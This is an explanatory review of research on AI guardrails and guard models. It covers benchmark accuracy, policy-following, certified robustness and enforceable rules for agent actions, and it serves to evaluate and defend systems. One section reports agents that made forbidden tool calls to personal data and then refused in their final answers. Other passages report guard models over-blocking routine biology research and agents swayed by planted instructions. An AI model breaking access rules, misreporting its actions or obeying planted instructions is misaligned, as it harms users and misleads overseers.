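TRACE, the August 2026 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, has 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of them unsafe. Four chat models responded to these prompts, producing 5,000 usable sets of prompt, reasoning and answer. Three other language models supplied most of the labels and reference passages. People who re-annotated 1,000 sets mostly agreed with the benchmark (Cohen's kappa of 0.84).

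Only three of the guard model families tested explain their verdicts. Each cell below gives the F1 for labels, then the score for evidence:

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 / 11.7 | 84.3 / 14.9 | 86.1 / 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 87.0 / 10.7 | 79.6 / 12.6 | 81.4 / 9.9 |
| Octopus-14B | 82.6 / 9.5 | 80.1 / 14.6 | 82.5 / 13.3 |

The evidence scores look terrible, but they depend on exact words:

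evidence score = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the guard model's evidence + words in the reference passage)

A guard model that gave a 40-word explanation containing an entire five-word reference passage would score only 22% (10 ÷ 45). A good paraphrase could score close to zero.

In one of the paper's examples, Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the answer as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the passages that made them unsafe. In another, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged a harmless question because it treated a general overview of investment products as unqualified financial advice.

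Guard models can also label a prompt correctly but misidentify the type of harm. PolyGuard-8B had the highest F1 for labelling prompts (91.2) but scored 16.6 for naming the risk category, compared with 62.3 for gpt-oss-safeguard. PolyGuard may have learned a different set of categories, but a company with separate rules for each category still couldn't rely on the categories it names.

### Changing the rule but not the case

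In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested whether a guard model's verdict depends on the policy, which TRACE doesn't do. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted that rule so that the correct verdict became "safe", and ran the model again. Qwen3-4B, a general chat model, switched to "safe" 64% of the time, and a version that reasons first did so 82% of the time. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained to read custom policies, did so only 36% of the time.

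DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect the verdicts. The comparison with Qwen3-4B may be unfair, though. Qwen3-4B had an F1 of only 26.9 with the full policy, and a model that rarely flags anything would do well on the deletion test if verdicts that were already "safe" before the deletion counted as switches.

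*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar weakness in Llama Guard, which often missed insults and profanity that the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, explicitly defines as rude. Llama 4, the general model from the same family, followed the policy. Training a model as a guard may therefore make it rely on a fixed definition of harm.

Different training can reduce this problem. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, tested guard models for images on 265 images under 28 policies. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity that a policy for a family app blocks. Their paired score gives credit only when a model handles such a change of policy correctly:

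| Model | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner's F1 is respectable only because a respectable F1 is easy to get here. If half the cases should be blocked, a model that blocks everything has an F1 of 67.

Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs that combine one image with a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. Part of the training penalty is

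max(0, m − (s_block − s_allow))

s_block and s_allow are the model's "unsafe" scores under the two policies, and m is the required gap between them. If m is 2 and the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, the gap is 0.5 and the penalty is 1.5. Because the image is the same under both policies, the model can lower the penalty only by responding to the policy. On policies absent from training, the model's paired score was 70.4, close to the 73.8 it scored on familiar ones, but its F1 fell from 86.8 to 67.0.

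Real policies also have exceptions and conditions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. The table shows how often they got the whole list right:

| Policy | Rules, on average | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 38.6% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 2.0% |
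| Rewritten with invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Scoring complete lists is strict because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, accuracy of about 96% per rule would produce either of GPT-5.5's first two results, so much of its first drop could come from having more rules to check. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the main problem seems to be the length and structure of the policy. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised, it got 42.3% of the lists with exceptions right.

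The errors resemble the example about Sam. When the rules were independent, models often matched a keyword without checking who had made a statement or whether the speaker rejected it. When rules had exceptions, models often applied an exception because a single phrase seemed to fit, and missed other details that ruled it out.

### Biology research and the wrong categories

LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, published in August 2026, tested six open guard models on 73 biology problems, of which 40 were routine research and 33 were tests for misuse. Llama Guard 4 had the highest accuracy at 58%, barely better than the 55% it would have scored by allowing everything. It caught 76% of the misuse tests but also blocked 22 of the 40 routine tasks.

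Most of the guard models blocked harmless tasks that named a well-known disease, including an Ebola diagnostic test, and the reasons they gave were often absurd. Qwen3Guard put work on malaria control under "Sexual Content", and Llama Guard 4 put the Ebola test under "Code Interpreter Abuse". Llama Guard 4 has a category that covers biological weapons, but over repeated runs it cited that category 34 times for legitimate research and only three times for misuse tests. When it blocked misuse tests, it usually labelled them code abuse, so even its correct blocks were poor evidence that it had detected a biological threat.

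Four of the six guard models never received LatchBio's policy and used their own categories, so their results can't show a failure to apply it. The problems also lay outside some guard models' training, and only Llama Guard 4's categories explicitly mention biological weapons. LatchBio sells audits like this one, so it has a commercial interest in finding faults.

The two guard models that did receive the policy also performed badly. Mistral's Shieldstral gave routine tasks a higher average violation score (0.072) than misuse tests (0.005), and changing the threshold can't fix scores that are in the wrong order.

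The other, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught eight of the 33 misuse tests and blocked 11 of the 40 routine tasks. The policy allows "defensive biology work that provides no such uplift", where "such uplift" means help towards biological weapons or dual-use pathogens and toxins. In its reasoning about the malaria project, the guard model correctly classified the work as defensive but treated any specific engineering design as uplift. This looks more like a misreading than a defensible interpretation, though a clearer clause might have prevented it.

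### Rankings depend on the test

In its June 2026 comparison with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis gave each guard model 7,232 prompts from three datasets and averaged the three F1 scores equally. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of the prompts and XSTest only 450, so a single XSTest prompt can affect the average far more than a single ToxicChat prompt. Artificial Analysis concludes that there is no single best guardrail, because misses and over-blocking cause different amounts of harm in different products.

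The comparison provides little evidence about whether guard models follow the policy they are given. Guard models that need a policy received a single broad one for all three datasets, although each dataset's annotators had their own standards. That policy allows romantic scenes between consenting adults, so a guard model that followed it would have lost points if a dataset's annotators had marked such a scene as toxic. NVIDIA's own *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) accepts a custom policy but ran without one.

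Rankings also change sharply between benchmarks. Llama Guard 4 came first in LatchBio's biology test, ahead of WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, but it came 14th of 18 at labelling TRACE's prompts, well behind both. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which used 79,331 samples of more general harmful content, found that a Qwen guard model with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, though it was a third the size of the Llama Guard tested. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guard models in eight domains and found that they specialised by domain. A company therefore can't assume that a guard model with a high overall ranking will apply the company's own rules.

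### Refusing in text but calling the tool

Even a correct refusal from an AI agent can be misleading, because the agent may already have done what it says it won't do. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six chat models simulated tools for tasks such as looking up patient records. In one version, they instructed the models not to access sensitive personal data without permission, and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools.

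In 219 of roughly 4,500 such runs, the model made a forbidden tool call and then refused in its final answer. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under these instructions to 79.3% for GPT-5.2 under instructions that encouraged tool use.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The tools ran before the final answer, so a model could have fetched the records and then refused to share them, though it would still have broken a rule about access. Claude's low rate partly reflects its tendency to avoid tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no tool calls in 74% of runs, and when the six models did use tools, each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

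Cartagena and Teixeira also tried a separate program that checked each call against fixed rules and blocked forbidden ones. Under neutral instructions, the program reduced leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. An auditor who reads only the final answers would miss these attempts.

### What an outside auditor would need

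An auditor who finds a bad block needs to know whether the policy is bad or the guard model applied it badly. The auditor first needs the exact policy text, including its exceptions. Next come the threshold and the score for each request, because verdicts alone can hide the difference. Suppose three guard models have a threshold of 0.5 and give these invented scores:

| Guard model | "Help me send this to Sam: you're an idiot" | "Help me report this from Sam: you're an idiot" |
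|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.12 |

The two requests differ only in whether the user is sending the insult or reporting it, which determines whether the policy's exception applies. A and B both block the two requests, but their scores differ. A's score barely changes between the requests, while B's is lower for the report but still above the threshold, so B might need only a higher threshold. C correctly blocks the insult and allows the report. If C also blocks a user who quotes the insult to ask for advice, the policy is probably at fault, because it makes an exception only for reports.

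A guard model could score one pair correctly by luck, so the auditor needs many pairs with different names, insults and phrasings. Deleting the exception from the policy and rerunning the same requests would test whether the scores depend on the policy text. Even a large set covers only the cases somebody thought to include, and a certificate would avoid that limit.

The auditor also needs several reviewers to apply the policy independently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three reasons why reviewers might disagree. Some may have misunderstood the task and need better training. The wording may be ambiguous, for example if it is unclear whether a ban on offensive language applies to teachers quoting it, in which case the company should rewrite the rule. Or reviewers may hold different values, which neither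 training nor rewording will settle. If the reviewers agree on what the policy requires but think the result is wrong, the policy needs to change.

Most outsiders can't run these checks on commercial systems. LatchBio points out that a refusal from these systems doesn't reveal whether a probe, a separate classifier or another safeguard caused it. An auditor would also need that information and, for agents, a log of tool calls. Companies have a good reason not to publish thresholds and scores, because attackers could use them to find requests that just get through. An audit would therefore probably require confidential access.

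## Can it be proved that a guardrail does what its designers intend?

Testing can find failures in a guardrail, but it can't rule out failures on inputs nobody tried. Even after 198,000 attempts to get past Cunningham and colleagues' system, nobody knows how many weaknesses the testers missed. A proof can cover untried inputs if somebody has defined exactly which inputs it applies to. For example, a short proof can cover every way of adding 20 tokens to a request from a vocabulary of 32,000, even though there are about 10⁹⁰ of them, far too many to test.

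Such a proof is difficult because designers want it to cover "every harmful request", which has no exact definition. For image classifiers, researchers often prove that the verdict stays the same if every pixel changes only slightly, which is reasonable because the picture still shows the same thing. Text has no equivalent, because changing one word turns "how do I kill a Python process" into "how do I kill a Python programmer", while a complete rewording can leave the meaning as it was. Researchers therefore choose a substitute for "harmful" that they can define exactly, and the value of the proof depends on how closely the substitute matches what the designers mean.

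### A box around harmful activations

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, define harm as a region of activation space. They trained three toxicity classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each classifier computes one activation vector for the whole text, and its last layer scores that vector as a linear probe would. They collected the activations of 10,000 toxic exchanges from ToxiGen and drew a box around them, with each side running from the lowest value to the highest along one axis. They first rotated the axes to make the box fit tightly, and rotated the classifier's weights to match, which leaves every score unchanged.

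A classifier passes if every point in the box scores above its threshold τ. The box contains infinitely many points, but checking one of them is enough. The raw score is a sum with one term, wᵢxᵢ, for each axis, so each term can take its lowest value independently of the others. If the weight wᵢ is positive, the term is lowest at the lower end of the side, lᵢ. If the weight is negative, it is lowest at the upper end, uᵢ. The lowest raw score in the box is therefore

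z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

The squashing function σ always rises with its input, so the point with the lowest raw score also has the lowest final score. If σ(z_min) is above τ, every point in the box has a final score above τ.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the weights are (2, −1) and b is 0.5. The box runs from 0.2 to 1 on the first axis and from 0.1 to 0.9 on the second. Then z_min = 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0, so the lowest score in the box is σ(0) = 0.5, and the whole box passes a threshold of 0.48. If one more harmful prompt extended the box to 1.0 on the second axis, z_min would be −0.1 and the lowest score 0.475, so the box would fail. This could happen even if every prompt used to build the box, including the new one, scored far above 0.48.

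In the experiment, the box failed for all three classifiers. Kezins and colleagues then grouped the activations into clusters and drew a smaller box around each one, but these sets of boxes failed too. Lowering the thresholds to more cautious values didn't change any of the results.

### Why the boxes failed

Some of the exchanges used to build the boxes scored far below the thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT (threshold 0.48), 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37) and 0.003 for Llama (threshold 0.80). A box's lowest score can't be higher than the score of any point in it, so a single box around all the exchanges had to fail. Running each classifier on the 10,000 exchanges would have revealed the same misses without building any boxes.

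Kezins and colleagues present these low scores as evidence that the failures are real and not a side effect of the box's shape. That is fair if the labels are right, but one of their two printed examples is hard to label. The user writes a list of sexist remarks, and the model replies about local news articles. Whether this exchange is toxic depends on whether the policy covers what users write or only what the model answers.

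The clustered boxes could be more informative, because the clustering method can leave stray points outside every box. However, the paper reports a single pass or fail for each set of boxes, and one bad box fails the whole set. The worst point in a box also combines the worst value on every axis, and there may be no text that produces such an activation. Kezins and colleagues can't check this, because they can't convert the points they find back into text.

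Even a pass would have guaranteed little for Llama. When the researchers built a box from 9,900 exchanges and tested it on 100 new toxic ones, only 23% of the new activations fell inside. They attribute this to Llama spreading its representations of harm over a wide area, but the number of dimensions probably explains much of it. On any one axis, a new point from the same source has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of the first 9,900. Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so if the axes were independent, only about 44% of new points would fall inside the range on all of them.

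GPT-2's box had the opposite problem. It captured 83% of the new toxic activations, but its precision was only 56%, so it also contained many harmless ones. A classifier that passed the test on this box would have to flag those too.

The proof also covers only the last layer. The earlier layers turn text into an activation, and they might turn a disguised request into one outside the box, where the guarantee doesn't apply. The same might happen with requests involving kinds of harm missing from the 10,000 exchanges, such as help with weapons.

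### Coverage as a probability

A box gives its empty corners the same importance as the places where harmful activations are common. As an alternative, Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, which describes the activations as one or more bell-shaped clouds. The raw scores from one cloud form a bell curve with mean m = w · μ + b and variance v = wᵀΣw, where μ is the cloud's centre and Σ describes its spread. Coverage is the share of that curve above the threshold:

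coverage = 1 − Φ( (ln(τ / (1 − τ)) − m) / √v )

The logarithm converts the threshold back into a raw score, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If m and v are both 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the raw threshold is 0 and the coverage is 84%. With several clouds, coverage is the average of their individual coverages, weighted by cloud size.

The table compares coverage with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless test exchanges. The "best" threshold best balanced misses and false positives on those exchanges, and the "cautious" threshold is the lowest score any toxic exchange received.

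| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Coverage, best threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Toxic exchanges caught, best threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Coverage, cautious threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |
| Harmless exchanges flagged, cautious threshold | 59% | 83% | 3% |

GPT-2 is the worst of the three at separating toxic from harmless text, yet it has the highest coverage at the best threshold. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the models differ in how stably they represent harm. But coverage may simply be a poor estimate of the share of harmful activations that a classifier would catch. Counting them directly gives 86% instead of 55% for BERT, and 100% instead of 80% for Llama. The counts are slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same test exchanges. But the bell curves may also fit badly, especially for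 Llama, where the fit left out correlations between the numbers in each activation.

At the cautious threshold, BERT had 100% coverage but a false-positive rate of 59%. The box test is exact for the region it describes, but coverage also depends on the assumption that harmful activations follow the fitted curve. People trying to get past a guardrail have no reason to follow that curve, since they would look for whatever lies in the uncovered part.

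### Erase-and-check

An earlier method gives a guarantee about text itself. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with harmful prompts that a filter already catches and considers every text made by adding at most d tokens to one of them.

The erase-and-check procedure runs a filter on the full text, then on the text without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It flags the text if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose the filter catches a harmful request but misses it once somebody adds five tokens to the end. If d is 20, one of the versions has exactly those five tokens removed, which makes it the original request. The filter catches that version, so the procedure flags the text. This holds whatever the five tokens are and however the filter works internally.

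The procedure's recall after any such addition is therefore at least as high as the filter's recall on plain harmful prompts. The filter's recall on those prompts was 92% with Llama 2 and 100% with a trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The 100% figure comes from 120 prompts in the same collection as DistilBERT's harmful training examples, so it may not hold for harmful requests from elsewhere.

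Additions in other places require more versions. The next table counts them for d = 6:

| Where the added tokens may be | Text of 14 tokens | Text of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | 70 | 5,986 |
| Scattered anywhere | 6,476 | About 1.4 quadrillion |

The harmless test prompts average about 14 tokens. For scattered additions, DistilBERT's time per prompt rose from 0.01 seconds with no erasing to 28 seconds with up to six tokens erased. The method is practical for additions at the end of a text but far too slow for additions scattered through a long document.

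Each extra version adds another chance of a false positive, as splitting long texts into chunks does. Kumar and colleagues report that the procedure still labelled at least 97% of harmless prompts correctly when it erased from the end. But those prompts were easy to classify, on subjects such as supply and demand or the life of Marie Curie. The question about killing a Python process would be a harder test, because erasing its last word leaves a question about killing a snake. The researchers reduced this problem by training DistilBERT on shortened harmless prompts and by telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" when a request was too short and incomplete.

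The guarantee covers only text added to a harmful request. If someone rewords the request itself, none of the shortened versions will match the original, so the proof no longer applies.

### Certificates that allow replaced words

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also allows for replaced words and altered images. The paper studies LLaVA-Guard, a guard model that judges text and images together, on memes whose text and image each look safe alone but are unsafe in combination.

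Their system makes 10,000 noisy copies of each input and runs the guard model on all of them. In every copy, each token that an attacker might control has a 25% chance of being swapped for a random one. If the attacker adds d tokens, the noise replaces all of them in 0.25ᵈ of the copies, which is 1.6% for three tokens and 0.0015% for eight. The system labels an input unsafe if more than about 0.0046% of the verdicts are unsafe, so these copies alone can be enough to trigger that label when d is small. The full proof uses a tighter bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) had already shown how to compute such bounds for text alone.

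The guarantees are small. Among 100 memes for which at least one method could certify something, the verdict was guaranteed to stay the same for an average of about three tokens added at the end. For replacements anywhere in the text, the average was about one token if only the text could change and a third of a token if the image could change too. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the verdict between safe and unsafe.

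Some of those switches may be correct, because one word can decide whether a text is harmful. In such cases, a larger certificate would make the guard model misclassify the changed text. The low threshold is also likely to block safe inputs, since an input counts as unsafe if the guard model would flag just 1 in 22,000 of its noisy copies. Each input took about 500 seconds on an H100, a powerful AI chip, which is too slow for live chat.

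### Rules about actions

Some rules for AI agents are much easier to specify because they concern what an agent does, not what a text means. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a guardrail can enforce by checking every tool call before the call runs. The main example is an assistant that can send emails and transfer money. Three rules forbid it from emailing personal data to unapproved recipients, paying any recipient more than a set amount per day, or sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

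Ray proves that such a guardrail can enforce a rule perfectly, without blocking any permitted action, if and only if two conditions hold. Every violation must happen at a definite moment, after which nothing can put it right, and the guardrail must be able to store enough history to recognise that moment. The payment limit meets both conditions. If the limit is 100 and a recipient has already received 70 today, the guardrail adds up the amounts and blocks a payment of 40. A rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed fails the first condition, because a missing confirmation could always still arrive, and the guardrail can't take back a payment it has already allowed.

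Even exact rules can be hard to check in advance. Ray shows that if a rule language has certain kinds of counters, no program can always determine whether a set of rules would ever block anything. A more limited language avoids this problem and can still express payment limits and withdrawn permission.

The proof assumes that the guardrail has correct facts about each action. That is realistic for amounts and dates, but only a fallible model can judge whether an email contains personal data. For such judgements, Ray uses a statistical guarantee. Ray sorts the judge model's scores for n known violations from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down, where δ is the acceptable miss rate. With 39 violations and a δ of 5%, the threshold is the second-lowest score. A new violation from the same source is equally likely to fall into any of the 40 places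 in the ranking, and the guardrail misses it only if it falls into one of the two places below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

With fewer than 19 known violations, the position rounds down to zero and the only safe threshold blocks everything. At 5%, this happened to all 23 judge models that Ray tested, because Ray used only about half of the 35 available violations to set the threshold. At 10%, the judge model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

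The guarantee also fails if new violations differ from the known ones. When Ray added a short misleading statement to the text that the judge models read, the share of violations missed at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models.

Ray also measured Llama Guard 3, which gives only a verdict. It caught 85% of violations in a small set of labelled tool calls and blocked 9% of permitted calls. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which outsiders plant instructions for an agent to find, it caught only 54% of the planted instructions (19 of 35) and blocked 10% of users' own requests. Llama Guard's categories concern harmful content, and a planted instruction to send a payment may contain nothing harmful. It is a violation because an outsider wrote it, but the guard model was given only the instruction. In a separate test, Ray gave judge models pairs of identical tool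 calls in which only the source of the instruction differed. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 of 123 pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 15.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next, which tests on fixed examples can't measure. In live runs, one guardrail cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 episodes, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls and lowered task success from 25% to 18%. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, five attacks succeeded only when the guardrail was on.

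### When the specification is wrong

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but the specification may not match what the designers wanted. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should sort a list. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper's benchmark includes 182 faulty pairings of a written requirement with a formal specification for a program, and the program passes verification in all of them.

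The same problem arises when somebody translates a guardrail's written policy into formal rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses a language model for the translation and proposes checking that every requirement in the policy has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule has a basis in the policy. These checks matter because a guardrail can't enforce a condition that the translation left out.

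Language models can help with checking, but they make mistakes. When a model was shown a requirement and a specification together and judged whether they matched, it averaged 80% to 84% accuracy across matching and mismatched pairs, depending on the formal language. Amster and colleagues raised this to between 88% and 93% by having one model describe the specification in plain English without seeing the requirement, and another compare the two descriptions. The separation helps because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret the specification as sorting. They tested textbook programs and competition mathematics, where the terms are usually more precise than those in a safety policy. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), which studied logic problems, found that a model acting as judge caught obvious inventions in translations but missed subtler changes.

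Even a perfectly translated policy may not express what its designers want. If the rule that limits payments to each recipient was meant to limit how much money a user could lose in a day, the guardrail would still let an agent pay the maximum to each of ten recipients. The proof would be valid and the formal rule would match the written one, so somebody would have to ask the designers what the limit was for to find the mistake.
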